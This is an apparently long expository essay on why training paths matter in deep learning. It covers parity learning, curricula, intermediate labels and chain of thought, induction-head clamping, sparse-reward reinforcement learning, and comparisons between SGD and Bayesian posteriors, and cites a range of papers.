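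Width matters more when examples are scarce. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) analysed two-layer networks in which each neuron starts with s of its n weights, chosen at random, set to 1 and the rest set to 0. The chance that a neuron's s inputs include all k relevant ones is about (s/n)^k. Training such a neuron only requires distinguishing the relevant inputs from s − k others, so it takes about (n/s)^(k−1) times fewer examples than training a neuron connected to everything. With n = 100, k = 4 and s = 20, that is 125 times fewer, and slightly more than one neuron in a thousand has all four relevant inputs. A layer of 10 neurons probably has none of these, while a layer of 5,000 has about six.

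They also derived a lower bound that treats data, width, time and luck as partly interchangeable. If r is the number of weights, T the number of steps, m the number of examples behind each gradient and δ the chance of success, then to learn every parity of k inputs the product r·T·m must be at least about

½·δ·(number of subsets of size k)

This is only a lower bound. For six inputs out of 50 and a 50% chance of success, a network with 5,000 weights meets it after 100 steps on batches of eight, but that much training would almost certainly fail in practice.

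Edelman and colleagues then trained networks about 200,000 times, varying the width from 10 to 100,000 and the size of the fixed dataset from 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, in fewer steps and with less data. Starting each neuron with only two nonzero weights helped further. On 16 classification tasks with real tabular data, width helped in almost all cases and sparse starting weights sometimes helped, though Edelman and colleagues regard those comparisons as preliminary.

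Effective width may be a more useful measure than the number of neurons. It is roughly the number of independent response patterns needed to approximate all the neurons' responses, so a thousand copies of one neuron have an effective width of 1. In *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) study an idealised learner with non-negative starting weights. They find that its effective width times the number of examples must reach about n^(k−1), up to logarithmic factors, before the gradient contains any information about the parity. With n = 100 and k = 4, an effective width of 10 requires about 100,000 examples and one of 1,000 requires about 1,000. Once the subset is known, a width proportional to k is enough. Similarly initialised neurons may add little effective width, which would explain why millions of them sped up learning so little in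 Barak and colleagues' experiments, but this is a guess because Singh and colleagues' learner is not ordinary SGD.

A static account can partly explain this by treating sparse starting weights as a prior that favours functions of few inputs. It less easily explains why a wide network needs fewer examples than a narrow one to find a rule that both can express.

### When the slope leads into a trap

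Parity is hard to learn because the gradient is weak, but in other problems a strong gradient leads training to a wrong solution. Researchers study these problems by generating labels with one network, the teacher, and training another, the student, to copy it. If the student has at least as many neurons as the teacher, a perfect solution exists, so if the student fails, training did not find that solution.

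*Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (Sandbrink, Martinelli et al., 2026) compared teacher networks of the same size whose neurons were arranged differently. In almost every setting, student networks did best when the teacher's neurons pointed in widely different directions, half adding to the output and half subtracting from it. They did worst when the teacher's neurons all lay within a narrow cone and added to the output. Results for randomly drawn teachers fell in between.

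Students failed in two ways. A ReLU neuron responds only on one side of a boundary, and in some students a boundary had moved beyond all the data, so the neuron either output zero on every example or was linear across all of them. In the other failures, every boundary was still among the data, but the student neurons had matched the teacher neurons incorrectly. In a two-neuron network, for example, both student neurons could match the same teacher neuron and leave the other unmatched. The similarity between student and teacher at the start predicted, better than chance, which students would succeed and which would fail in the first way, but it did not predict the second kind of failure.

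Sandbrink and colleagues then made the output weights learn faster and the biases, which shift the neurons' boundaries, learn more slowly. More students succeeded because fewer neurons drifted out of range. Speeding up the biases had the opposite effect. Changing these relative speeds does not change the loss at any setting of the weights, so the minima stay in place and only the paths to them change. The experiment is therefore one of the cleaner demonstrations that the path matters, although it tests whether a student reaches a perfect fit, not which of several perfect fits it reaches.

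*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) explains how one kind of local minimum traps training. Its teacher and student networks add up the outputs of their ReLU neurons. In simulations from 10,000 random starts with a 17-neuron teacher, students with 17 neurons often stopped at one of a few distinct loss levels. Each level corresponds to the number of student neurons pointing away from the teacher neurons they should match. The remaining neurons turn slightly to offset the resulting error, until the slope of the loss is zero and the misdirected neurons can't turn back without raising the loss.

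Students with 18 neurons still got stuck at such levels, but with 19 the losses clustered near zero. Seventeen neurons could already express the target, but the additional ones make some of the traps unstable, so descent can leave them. The additional neurons provide this benefit as well as better starting positions, whereas Edelman and colleagues' lucky starts involve only better starting positions.

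### Hard targets without bad minima

Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) show in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that a network without traps can still fail to learn something it can express. They studied tree tensor networks, which extend deep linear networks from a chain to a tree. Each node combines several inputs and, like multiplication, is linear in each one when the others are held fixed. Even if each branch carries only two numbers, such a network can compute any logical formula that uses each input once, including parity.

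For every target the network can express, a local minimum is provably global if its weights are the smallest that compute its function. Even if the weights are larger, some path leads to lower loss without the loss ever rising along the way. But parities of an unknown subset of the inputs remain hard to learn in these networks, for the same reason as in ordinary ones. An older theorem by Kearns shows that no method can learn them efficiently from averages of limited precision.

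Furman and colleagues propose very flat saddles as a possible cause. For a parity of n inputs, a half-learned solution sits at a saddle of order at least n/2, so moving a small distance ε away lowers the loss by at most about ε^(n/2). With 20 inputs and ε = 0.1, that is around 10^−10. They conjecture that other hard targets have similar saddles. We therefore can't predict much about whether a network will learn something in practice just from knowing that a downhill path exists, and a kinetic account has to consider how steep the path is.

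### What worst-case proofs leave open

The bound G²/|H| applies to a target drawn from a large family of uncorrelated functions. It depends less on the inputs being uniformly random, since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a similar result for periodic functions of a weighted sum when the inputs follow a smooth distribution, such as a Gaussian. But natural tasks rarely resemble targets drawn from such a family. A parity with one wrong input is no better than a coin toss, whereas a spam filter that recognises half of the telltale words is already better than one that recognises none.

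*Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) proves that, on certain input distributions, a gradient-based algorithm learns functions that shallow networks can't express efficiently. Furman and colleagues say the relevant difference from parity is an assumption about local correlations, under which the intermediate parts of the circuit carry some information about the final label.

The hardness results rule out some explanations of why deep learning works. It isn't enough that a network can express the target and that the loss landscape has no bad minima, because parity can meet both conditions and still be hard to learn. Targets that networks learn in practice must have some helpful property that parity lacks. Partial credit is a plausible candidate, but the proofs don't show that natural data provide it. Barak and colleagues leave open how often tasks such as language processing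 and program synthesis contain parity-like parts.

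## Does supplying the missing steps change what is learned?

The staircase experiments compare different targets, so they can't show what happens when one target comes with more or fewer intermediate steps. Other researchers have kept the target fixed and reordered the examples, labeled intermediate results, or frozen finished parts of the network while the rest trains. If the kinetic account is right, supplying a missing step should let the network learn a solution it otherwise couldn't, and removing a step should keep it from learning whatever builds on that step. But some of these changes also alter the loss or add information to the data, so a static account could also explain the results.

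### The same examples in a different order

Changing only the order of the examples avoids this ambiguity. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) trained networks on parities using two kinds of example. In dense examples, each of the 100 inputs is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In sparse examples, each input is +1 99% of the time, so an example contains one −1 on average. If x₇ is the only −1, the label is −1 when x₇ belongs to the parity and +1 when it doesn't, so a single example shows whether x₇ matters.

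Sparse examples in effect turn a parity into a staircase. Write each input as x_i = μ + z_i, where μ is its average and z_i is its deviation from that average. The parity of five inputs then equals

μ⁵ + μ⁴(z₁ + … + z₅) + μ³(z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + …) + … + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅

In dense examples μ is 0, which leaves only the last product. In sparse examples μ is 0.98, so all the lower steps are present, starting with the single inputs. The label's covariance with each relevant input is 0.98⁴ − 0.98⁶, or about 0.037, and with every other input it is zero. If only 1% of the examples are sparse and SGD trains on them shuffled among the rest, the difference in covariance between relevant and irrelevant inputs shrinks by a factor of 100.

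Abbe and colleagues compared a curriculum with standard training on a parity of five inputs, using a network with four hidden layers and datasets of 10,000 to a million examples. The curriculum starts with the sparse examples alone and moves to the whole dataset once the loss on them is below 0.01, while standard training uses the whole dataset from the start. When sparse examples were very rare, standard training needed about a million examples to reach near-perfect accuracy on new data, which is enough to learn the parity without any sparse examples. The curriculum needed fewer for some mixtures, and its advantage was greatest when 1% of the examples were sparse. In a further test, standard training needed more data as the parity grew longer, while 100,000 examples were enough for the curriculum to learn every parity they tried.

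This is some of the best evidence for the kinetic account so far. Both procedures used the same network and examples, and continued until the training loss was low. For some dataset sizes, the network learned the rule with one order of examples but not the other. A Bayesian posterior depends on which examples the dataset contains but not on their order, so it can't explain the difference.

Abbe and colleagues also measured training time with fresh examples at every step. Training with the curriculum took the same number of steps whatever the share of sparse examples in the mixture, while standard training took longer as that share fell. This comparison is less controlled, because the curriculum here also gives the network more sparse examples. When half the examples were sparse, the curriculum hurt training.

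Their theorem covers parities of six or more inputs when the share of sparse examples is below about d^−(3+δ), for some positive δ. With the curriculum, a two-layer network learns the parity in about d steps. Without it, no fully connected network of similar size can learn the parity in fewer than about d^(1+δ) steps, if training adds noise to the gradients. For 100 inputs, and ignoring constants, the theorem applies only when fewer than one example in a million is sparse, so finding enough of them to start the curriculum would take an enormous dataset. The proof also assumes that the two layers are trained one after the other. The experiments did not need sparse examples to be this rare or the layers to be trained separately.

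The benefit doesn't extend to every target. For x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ + ½x₆x₇⋯x₁₁, the curriculum sped up learning of the first product but not the second. For ½(x₁x₂ + x₁x₂⋯x₆), it hardly helped. Abbe and colleagues conclude that starting with sparse examples mostly helps with a target's lowest-degree monomial.

### Labels for intermediate results

A more direct way to supply missing steps is to give the network the intermediate answers. Wies, Levine and Shashua did this for parities of half the inputs in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022). They split the relevant inputs into pairs and labelled the product of each pair, then the product of each pair of pairs, and so on up to the whole parity. A parity of 16 inputs gives 15 labels, each the product of two inputs or two earlier labels.

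The network learns to output these labels in order. During training it receives the correct earlier labels as extra inputs, which is called teacher forcing. At test time it has to use its own predictions, so mistakes can build up. But Wies and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the individual steps' error rates. If each of 15 steps fails on 0.1% of examples when the earlier labels are correct, the final answer is wrong at most 1.5% of the time.

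They proved that a simple recurrent network with these labels learns the parity in a number of updates that is polynomial in the number of inputs. Without the labels, training on the exact gradient needs exponentially many updates. They then trained transformers the size of BERT-base on parities of half the bits in inputs of 8 to 256 bits. A transformer easily learned the 32-bit task with intermediate labels, but had learned nothing after more than two million steps without them.

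However, the labels add information as well as steps. Wies and colleagues extend their theorem to any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, provided the network gets a label for every logic gate in a circuit that computes it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn some of these functions from the final answers alone. For those functions, the labels overcome a difficulty that every efficient algorithm faces, not just gradient descent. The parity experiment is better evidence about the effect of the steps themselves, because Gaussian elimination can recover the relevant inputs from the final answers.

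Wies and colleagues leave open whether a few intermediate labels could give the same advantage. The leap suggests that they would help much less. With a single label halfway through a parity of 16 inputs, the network must first find a parity of eight inputs, then the product of that label and the remaining eight. The largest leap falls from 16 to 9, which makes the search much faster but still very slow.

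### Why the labels aren't always enough

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, used the same pairwise scheme to study chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate results before its answer. Their transformer applies its single layer repeatedly to its own output. They gave it 100,000 examples of 64 bits each and compared four ways of training it to compute the parity of 8, 16 or 32 of those bits.

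The network made no progress when it was trained only on final answers, even when several layers replaced the repeated one. It did learn when training added both labels for the intermediate results and teacher forcing, which supplied the correct earlier results. When it had to work from its own earlier results, the labels reduced its errors on the intermediate steps, but its final answers on the 32-input parity were never better than chance. An early mistake spoils every later step, so the last product is informative only if all the results it depends on are right.

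The fourth method fixed this without teacher forcing by setting the later results to zero until the earlier ones were informative, so the network effectively learned one level of the tree at a time. The loss fell in clear stages, and the network solved the parity. A labelled step therefore helps only once the results it builds on are reliable.

Kim and Suzuki also proved that one gradient update is enough with teacher forcing and somewhat more than d² examples. Suppose that m is the product of inputs a and b. The gradient contains averages of m times pairs of earlier items. This average is 1 for the correct pair, because m·a·b is always 1, and its size is typically about 1/√n for a wrong pair, where n is the number of examples. With 100,000 examples that is about 0.003, so the correct pair stands out in the first gradient. But Kim and Suzuki built the rule for multiplying two bits into the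 network, so it only had to find which positions to multiply. An ordinary transformer would also have to learn the multiplication.

### More room to work, or the right steps?

Writing out intermediate results also gives a model more computation before it answers, and that may be why it helps. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of extra computation from that of the steps themselves in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* They gave transformers a list of connections among 2n points, which form either one loop or two loops of equal size, and asked whether two of the points are in the same loop. Any n − 1 of the connections look the same in both cases, so a network must consider at least n together to learn anything about the answer. A transformer with 10 million weights failed to learn the task within 100,000 iterations once n reached 7.

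Abbe and colleagues found that a decoder-only transformer learned the task easily when they trained it to write down the path from the starting point in a scratchpad, which holds its working before the answer. But for a related task with three points, they proved that a scratchpad of polynomial length doesn't help if training doesn't supervise what the model writes in it. The proof covers an idealised form of training. They conjecture that the same holds whenever the answer depends on many parts of the input at once. On this evidence, the benefit comes from the supervised steps rather than the extra room for computation.

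The form of the steps also affected which solution the network learned. In one experiment, a model trained to follow paths of six steps was tested on paths of twelve. With an ordinary scratchpad, it reached perfect accuracy on the shorter paths but failed on the longer ones. With an inductive scratchpad, where the model sees only the question and its latest step, it succeeded on both. With suitable input formats, models using inductive scratchpads also generalized from 30 bits to 50 or 55 on parity, and from 10 digits to 18 on addition. Another version of the addition scratchpad generalized from 4 digits to 26 but required a less natural number format.

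Networks trained with either scratchpad fit the training data, so the two kinds of scratchpad lead to different solutions. The difference may not come from the route training takes, though. The inductive scratchpad prevents the network from using earlier steps, which rules out some solutions that the ordinary scratchpad allows. A static account could explain the improvement by that restriction.

### Holding finished parts in place

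Experiments with labels show that easier subtasks help, but not which internal parts a network normally has to assemble. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested this by clamping, which means fixing some of a network's internal signals, throughout training, at the values a finished component would produce. Their two-layer transformer saw two images, each followed by a label, and then had to give the label for a third image from the same class as one of them. The labels changed from one sequence to the next, so the network couldn't memorise them.

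The network chose equally between the two labels during a long plateau, then its loss dropped suddenly as induction heads formed. For an induction head to work, an attention head in the first layer has to carry information about each image forward to the label after it. The induction head then has to match the new image to the right label and copy that label to the output. Singh and colleagues studied a network with a single active head in its second layer and clamped different parts of it.

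| Parts clamped | Left to learn | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | All three parts | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| First-layer head | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | First-layer head and matching | Small plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| First-layer head and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential fall |
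| First-layer head and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential fall |

We would expect this from three factors that multiply, as in the earlier product example. Singh and colleagues found the same pattern in a toy model that uses the product of three learned vectors. The role of copying was less expected because earlier work had concentrated on the first two parts.

They also used clamping to explain why some datasets delay the sudden drop. Increasing the number of image classes made matching take longer to learn but not copying, while increasing the number of labels did the reverse. These separate effects support the division into parts more strongly than the loss curves alone, since almost any shortening of a task speeds up training.

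Clamping changed the timing, but the network could build the whole circuit without it. Extra capacity also helped, since each of the eight second-layer heads could learn the task as the only active head, but did so later than the full network. A network can therefore learn a circuit whose parts are useful mainly in combination, if there are only a few parts and their starting slopes are large enough.

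### Taking a step away

Researchers have also done the reverse, blocking a step in a masked language model. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* shows that some of BERT's attention heads abruptly come to link grammatically related words during a steep fall in the loss, between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Soon afterwards, the model gets better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. To test whether this ability depends on the links, Chen and colleagues added a loss term that penalised attention between grammatically connected words.

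With the penalty in place throughout training, the links didn't form, the later rise in grammatical accuracy didn't happen, and the model ended with a higher loss on its ordinary task. This shows that BERT needs the links. Because the penalty was still active at the end, it doesn't show whether BERT needs them to learn grammar or just to use it. Rewarding the links throughout training improved the model early on but made it worse later. Supplying a step early can therefore do harm if it keeps the model from learning something else.

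Temporary suppression tests more directly whether the path training takes affects what is learned, because the loss afterwards is the same as in ordinary training. When Chen and colleagues applied the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps, the model did better at 100,000 steps than one trained normally. They suggest that the delay gave the model time to learn a competing strategy, which the grammatical links normally displace. The advantage was no longer statistically significant after longer training, so the lasting effect may be small.

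Longer suppression had the opposite effect. Under the penalty, the competing strategy appeared at around 6,000 steps, and models did worst if the penalty ended while that strategy was emerging. A penalty that continued past that point damaged performance and blocked the grammatical links long after it ended. These runs suggest that the network can easily build the links only during a limited period. However, the runs used three random seeds, and because the analysis stopped at 300,000 steps, it can't show whether the links would eventually have formed.

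### Logic before language

In *Logic Before Language* (2026), Cheng, Aletras and Valentino gave a transformer a possible foundation for language before training it on text. They first trained the model, which had 254 million weights, on 2.5 billion tokens of formal derivations, in which each step follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic. They then discarded the parts tied to the logical symbols, kept the rest of the weights, and trained the model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text.

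The logic-trained model averaged 87.4% accuracy on 17 tasks, which included word forms, reading comprehension and combinations of simpler operations, compared with 77.3% for a model that started from random weights. The logic-trained model also reached 80% after 36 billion fewer tokens of ordinary text. Starting with bracket-matching languages instead of logic gave 80.3%, and starting with procedures such as sorting gave 76.8%. Both of those models had about as much symbolic training as the logic-trained one, so the extra tokens don't explain the gain from logic.

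The final models predicted ordinary text almost equally well, with a perplexity (lower is better) of 11.07 after logic training and 11.18 without it. A model's earlier training can therefore make a large difference to its skills while barely affecting its average loss. Different starting weights led to different endpoints under the same later training, as the kinetic account predicts.

But the experiment doesn't show what the missing step is. The derivations may teach reusable operations, or they may leave the weights at a scale or in an arrangement that suits language. Cheng and colleagues found that the logic-trained model's internal representations varied along fewer directions and that this difference persisted through 100 billion tokens, but either explanation could account for that. Their average also leaves out skills that none of their models learned well, because they kept only tasks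 on which at least one model reached 80%. Biderman and colleagues point out that a search over enough training procedures could produce a desired property without anyone understanding why.

### When the only signal is a reward

In the experiments above, the network learns from correct answers or correct text. In reinforcement learning, a model instead makes attempts, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. With a sparse reward, the model gets nothing unless the whole attempt succeeds, so training can't reinforce a successful behaviour that the model never produces.

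Suppose that solving a problem requires two moves, each of which the model makes with probability 0.01, independently of the other. It makes both with probability 0.0001. In 64 attempts, the chance of at least one complete success is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^64 ≈ 0.6%

If the first move earns a reward by itself, the chance of at least one rewarded attempt in 64 is 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47%. The first reward then comes after about two problems on average, compared with about 157 without the partial reward. Once the first move is reliable, the model completes the whole behaviour with probability close to 0.01, so the second move is about as easy to find as the first was.

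If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two moves, the expected reward is p₁p₂, which has the same form as the products of weights in earlier sections. Its slope with respect to p₁ is p₂, or 0.01, while a reward for the first move alone has a slope of 1. The partial reward has to lead to the second move, because a model could also learn to make the first move and stop.

This makes it important to know which behaviours a model already produces occasionally before reinforcement learning starts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when each had many attempts. This suggests that the training mostly increased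 the frequency of solutions the original models could already produce, and made some rare ones rarer.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *ProRL*. After much longer training on a wider range of tasks, their model solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. The two results are compatible, since both the length of training and the choice of tasks differed. Failing every attempt also doesn't show that the original model could never produce a solution. If a solution has a probability of 0.001 per attempt, 256 attempts will miss it about 77% of the time, but it will probably appear during training that samples many thousands of attempts.

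*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* tests a method that gives the model the first steps of a correct solution and rewards it for finishing. The method reveals fewer steps as the model improves. On an artificial task with hidden parity constraints, the model generalised when trained this way, but not when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning or on full solutions. The method also helped models solve mathematics problems that they didn't solve with reinforcement learning alone. The revealed steps add information, as the intermediate labels for parity do, but they also bring the model close enough to a solution to earn a reward.

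### Digital organisms and their limits as a comparison

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) ran a similar experiment on evolution in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*. They let populations of small computer programs copy themselves with random mutations. Programs that performed certain logical functions received more processing time, so they reproduced faster. The most complex function compares two strings of bits and marks the positions where they agree. The programs had to build it from a much simpler logical operation.

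The complex function evolved in 23 of 50 populations when eight simpler functions were also rewarded, and in none of 50 when it was the only function rewarded. If rewarding the simpler functions had made no difference, the chance of all 23 successes falling in the first group would have been about four in a billion. No particular simpler function was essential, so the complex function evolved by several routes.

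The reward scheme is more like supplying intermediate labels than ordinary training on a single loss, because the researchers chose simpler functions and rewarded each one. The experiment shows that such steps can make a complex function reachable, but not that an ordinary task would provide them.

Evolution tries random mutations, whereas SGD computes the slope of the loss for every weight at once. But a mutation can change a whole instruction in one step, so a network could have to cross a plateau in the loss to reach some functions that are one mutation away for evolution.

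A population can also keep many variants alive, whereas an ordinary training run has only one set of weights. In some of Lenski and colleagues' populations, a mutation that was harmful when it appeared later became part of the complex function. When noise raises the loss during SGD, there is no second copy of the network to fall back on. Reinforcement learning is somewhere between the two because it tries out whole behaviours, as evolution does, but then uses a gradient to adjust all the weights that produced them.

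## When do the path and the endpoint favour different solutions?

Two training runs can use the same network and data and reach the same training loss but have different histories. If the one with an unusual history consistently ends with a worse function, the list of possible endpoints can't explain why. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) ran this comparison on standard image classifiers in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*.

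### The same data and loss after a bad start

Liu and colleagues copied each training image several times, blanked out a random set of pixels in each copy, and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network until it had memorised these labels, then trained it on the original images with the correct labels. For comparison, they trained an identical network on the correct labels from ordinary random weights. With plain SGD, both versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer classifier, reached 100% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images. On new images, the network that started from random weights averaged 84.8%, while the one that had first memorised random labels averaged 56.0%.

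The network with the bad start moved only about 0.21 times the size of its final weights while it learned the correct labels, compared with 0.95 for the ordinary network. Yet the bad solution was no further from the random starting weights than the good one (0.88 against 0.95), so distance doesn't explain why SGD normally avoids it.

The two solutions do differ in static properties. In the team's measurements on a larger classifier, the bad solutions had larger weights, and small changes to an image more easily changed their answers. But any bias SGD has toward simple solutions was too weak to undo the bad start. Treating the memorising weights as a different prior would only make the training history part of that prior.

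Liu and colleagues then added three common training aids. Data augmentation trains the network on shifted and flipped copies of the images, a weight penalty discourages large weights, and momentum adds part of the previous step to each new one.

| Added to plain SGD | Test accuracy from random weights | Test accuracy after memorising random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
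| Weight penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Any two of the aids together brought the gap below one percentage point. A static account can explain part of this, because augmentation and the penalty change the loss function, so the bad solution may no longer be a minimum. Momentum does not change the loss function, so its effect must come from changing the path the weights take. At the strength Liu and colleagues used, momentum makes steps up to ten times longer when successive gradients point the same way. They kept to standard learning rates and noted that briefly using a very large one might also let plain SGD escape the bad solution. The experiment shows that training history can determine which solution plain SGD reaches, but also that fairly ordinary changes to training can remove this effect.

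### Equal descriptions, unequal routes

A target's length and accuracy don't determine how easily SGD can learn it. Consider two targets, A and B, on 100 random +1/−1 inputs:

A = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₄ + x₁x₂x₅ + x₁x₂x₆

B = x₁ + x₂ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₃x₄x₆ + x₃x₅x₆ + x₄x₅x₆

Targets A and B each have two single-input terms and four products of three inputs, and fitting any one of these terms removes a sixth of the squared error. Specifying either target means choosing a pair of inputs and a separate group of four. There are about 18 billion ways to do this, so each target takes 34 bits to specify. Each output value also occurs as often in A as in B.

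However, their leaps differ. After learning x₁ and x₂, a network can build A by finding one new input at a time, but to build B it must find three at once. If the leap conjecture is right, SGD needs around 100 steps for A and 10,000 for B, ignoring constant factors and special coefficients.

This still compares two tasks. One could make A and B rival solutions to a single task by placing them on separate groups of inputs and pairing the examples so that both always give the same label. A learner that scored solutions only by length and accuracy would score A and B equally, but SGD should usually fit the data with A before it finds the larger products in B. This is a prediction, not an experimental result, and the pairing creates correlations between the groups that might give SGD other ways to reach a solution. Networks that compute A may also have different local learning coefficients from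 those that compute B, so a static account based on weight space could still favour one of them.

### Solutions that efficient algorithms miss

The binary perceptron is a single neuron whose weights are each +1 or −1. It must satisfy a list of constraints, each of which limits its weighted sum on one random pattern. In the symmetric version, the sum must stay within a fixed distance of zero. All solutions satisfy every constraint, so they have the same training loss.

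Earlier work had shown that almost all solutions of the symmetric version are isolated, even when there are few constraints per weight, yet some simple algorithms still found solutions. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, proved that when constraints are few, a rare cluster of connected solutions stretches across almost the whole space, and that an efficient algorithm finds solutions in such a cluster with high probability. According to *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (2024), the share of solutions that are clustered shrinks to zero as the neuron grows. The algorithm therefore reliably finds a kind of solution that a uniform random draw from all solutions would almost never give.

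This contradicts the idea that the total volume of each kind of solution predicts which kind an algorithm finds. A static account based on local entropy is still consistent with the result, since local entropy would single out the cluster. The proof also concerns a specially designed algorithm, not SGD, and with random patterns there is no rule to generalise. For a version of the problem with a threshold of zero, solutions typically exist up to about 0.83 constraints per weight, but no known efficient algorithm works close to that limit. A better algorithm might still reach it.

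Pseudorandom functions, from cryptography, are a more extreme case. Such a function is quick to compute for anyone who has its secret key, but no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish its answers from random ones. Cryptographers believe these functions exist, though nobody has proved it. Suppose the key has 128 bits and each answer is +1 or −1. An ideal Bayesian learner that knows everything except the key needs only about 150 examples to identify it. A wrong key matches them all with probability about 2^−150, so the expected number of wrong keys that match is about 2^−22, or one in four million.

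A moderately large network can express a pseudorandom function, because anything quick to compute has a reasonably small circuit. But efficient training can't teach a network to predict the function's answers on new inputs better than chance. If it could, training and testing a network would be an efficient way to distinguish the function from random answers, and no efficient method can do that for a pseudorandom function.

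The same conflict arises for a posterior over the network's weights. If random weights compute the function with probability 2^−1,000,000, the earlier volume calculation implies that about 14 million examples are enough for good solutions to dominate the posterior. A network that SGD has trained on those examples might memorise them, but it would do no better than chance on new ones. So no efficient training method can match the posterior on every target. This limit applies to all efficient algorithms, though, and we can't infer from it how often SGD departs from the posterior on ordinary data.

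### Where the posterior moves on and SGD stays

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compares SGD and the posterior on a network small enough to analyse exactly. The network compresses six features into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct all six from them. Only one feature is active at a time. The weights represent each feature as an arrow in the plane, and in many solutions the tips of the arrows form the corners of a regular polygon. In a 5-gon, five features have arrows that reach the corners, and the sixth has an arrow of length zero.

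| Solution | Loss | Local learning coefficient λ |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.0687 | 7 |
| 5-gon with a constant guess for the sixth feature | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| 6-gon | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

The 6-gon has the lowest loss, but it fixes three numbers that the 5-gon leaves free: two for the sixth arrow and one for the feature's bias. Each adds ½ to λ. The free energy formula therefore favours the 5-gon below about 600 examples and the 6-gon above that. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior and found the switch between 600 and 700.

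They then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples, starting some runs near a four-sided arrangement. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus that matched solutions the theory had identified, and the estimated λ rose as the loss fell. But Chen and colleagues never saw SGD move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, even though the posterior favours the 6-gon at this amount of data. They suggest that the move may be possible but very unlikely at any given step.

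In the longest sequence of moves they list, SGD stopped at the 5-gon with a constant guess, even though the main terms of the free energy formula rank this solution below the 6-gon for any amount of data. It ranks lower because it has the same λ as the 6-gon and a higher loss.

Chen and colleagues propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Whenever SGD moves from one kind of solution to another, the posterior should make the same switch at some number of examples. Their analysis supported this for all but two of the moves they observed, and was inconclusive for those two. The hypothesis is fairly easy to satisfy, because training already lowers the loss and the main additional requirement is that λ rises. If the hypothesis is right, the posterior limits which moves SGD can make without determining which of them a run will make.

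*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, treats the relation between SGD and the posterior as a central open question. One of its problems, "Opposing staircases", is to prove or refute that in deep linear networks a suitable measure of complexity rises as the loss falls from one saddle to the next. The local learning coefficient can't be used unchanged, because it describes the volume around a minimum. Near a saddle some weights have lower loss, so the volume of weights that are at least nearly as good doesn't shrink to zero.

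Levine suggests measuring the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. The two-weight network with loss ½(1 − ab)² shows a problem with this. Near the saddle at a = b = 0, the loss differs from its value at the saddle by about |ab|. In the square between −1 and 1, the region where |ab| is below ε has an area of roughly 4ε·log(1/ε), so the exponent λ of ε is 1. At the minimum λ is ½, so it falls between the saddle and the minimum when it should rise. Networks with more modes may behave differently, because λ is larger at their final minimum.

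SGD can also stay at a solution that the posterior no longer favours, even when no barrier blocks the way out. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* attributes this to gradient noise that vanishes at some minima. Suppose the correct output is always zero but the labels are noisy. If a model predicts w·x, individual examples still change the weight at w = 0. If it predicts w²·x, every update contains a factor of w and is therefore zero at w = 0. This second minimum is more degenerate, so the posterior favours it, but SGD also gets stuck there.

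In simulations of a one-weight model with two degenerate minima, the posterior concentrated on the more degenerate one, but SGD runs that began near the other never left it. In a two-weight model, a line of minima led to a more degenerate point without any barrier. SGD reached that point when the loss had ordinary curvature across the line, but stopped partway along the line when the loss was degenerate in that direction too. These models are far simpler than real networks, but they show that a region can contain a large volume of good weights and still be hard for SGD to reach.

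### A posterior corrected for accessibility

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to include such obstacles in the Bayesian description. They treat late training as diffusion through a porous material, where λ describes the shape of the pores and a second number, the spectral dimension d_s, describes how quickly a run spreads through them. The distance a run travels in time t then grows like

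t^(d_s/2λ)

For ordinary random motion the exponent is ½, so a run with a hundred times as many steps travels ten times as far. Hennick and De Baerdemacker measured an exponent of 0.33 for a language model with a million weights, and 0.004 for ResNet18. At those rates, training for a hundred times as many steps would take the language model 4.6 times as far and ResNet18 only 2% further.

Within a region where λ is roughly constant, they derive a steady distribution over weights proportional to

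e^(−L/D)

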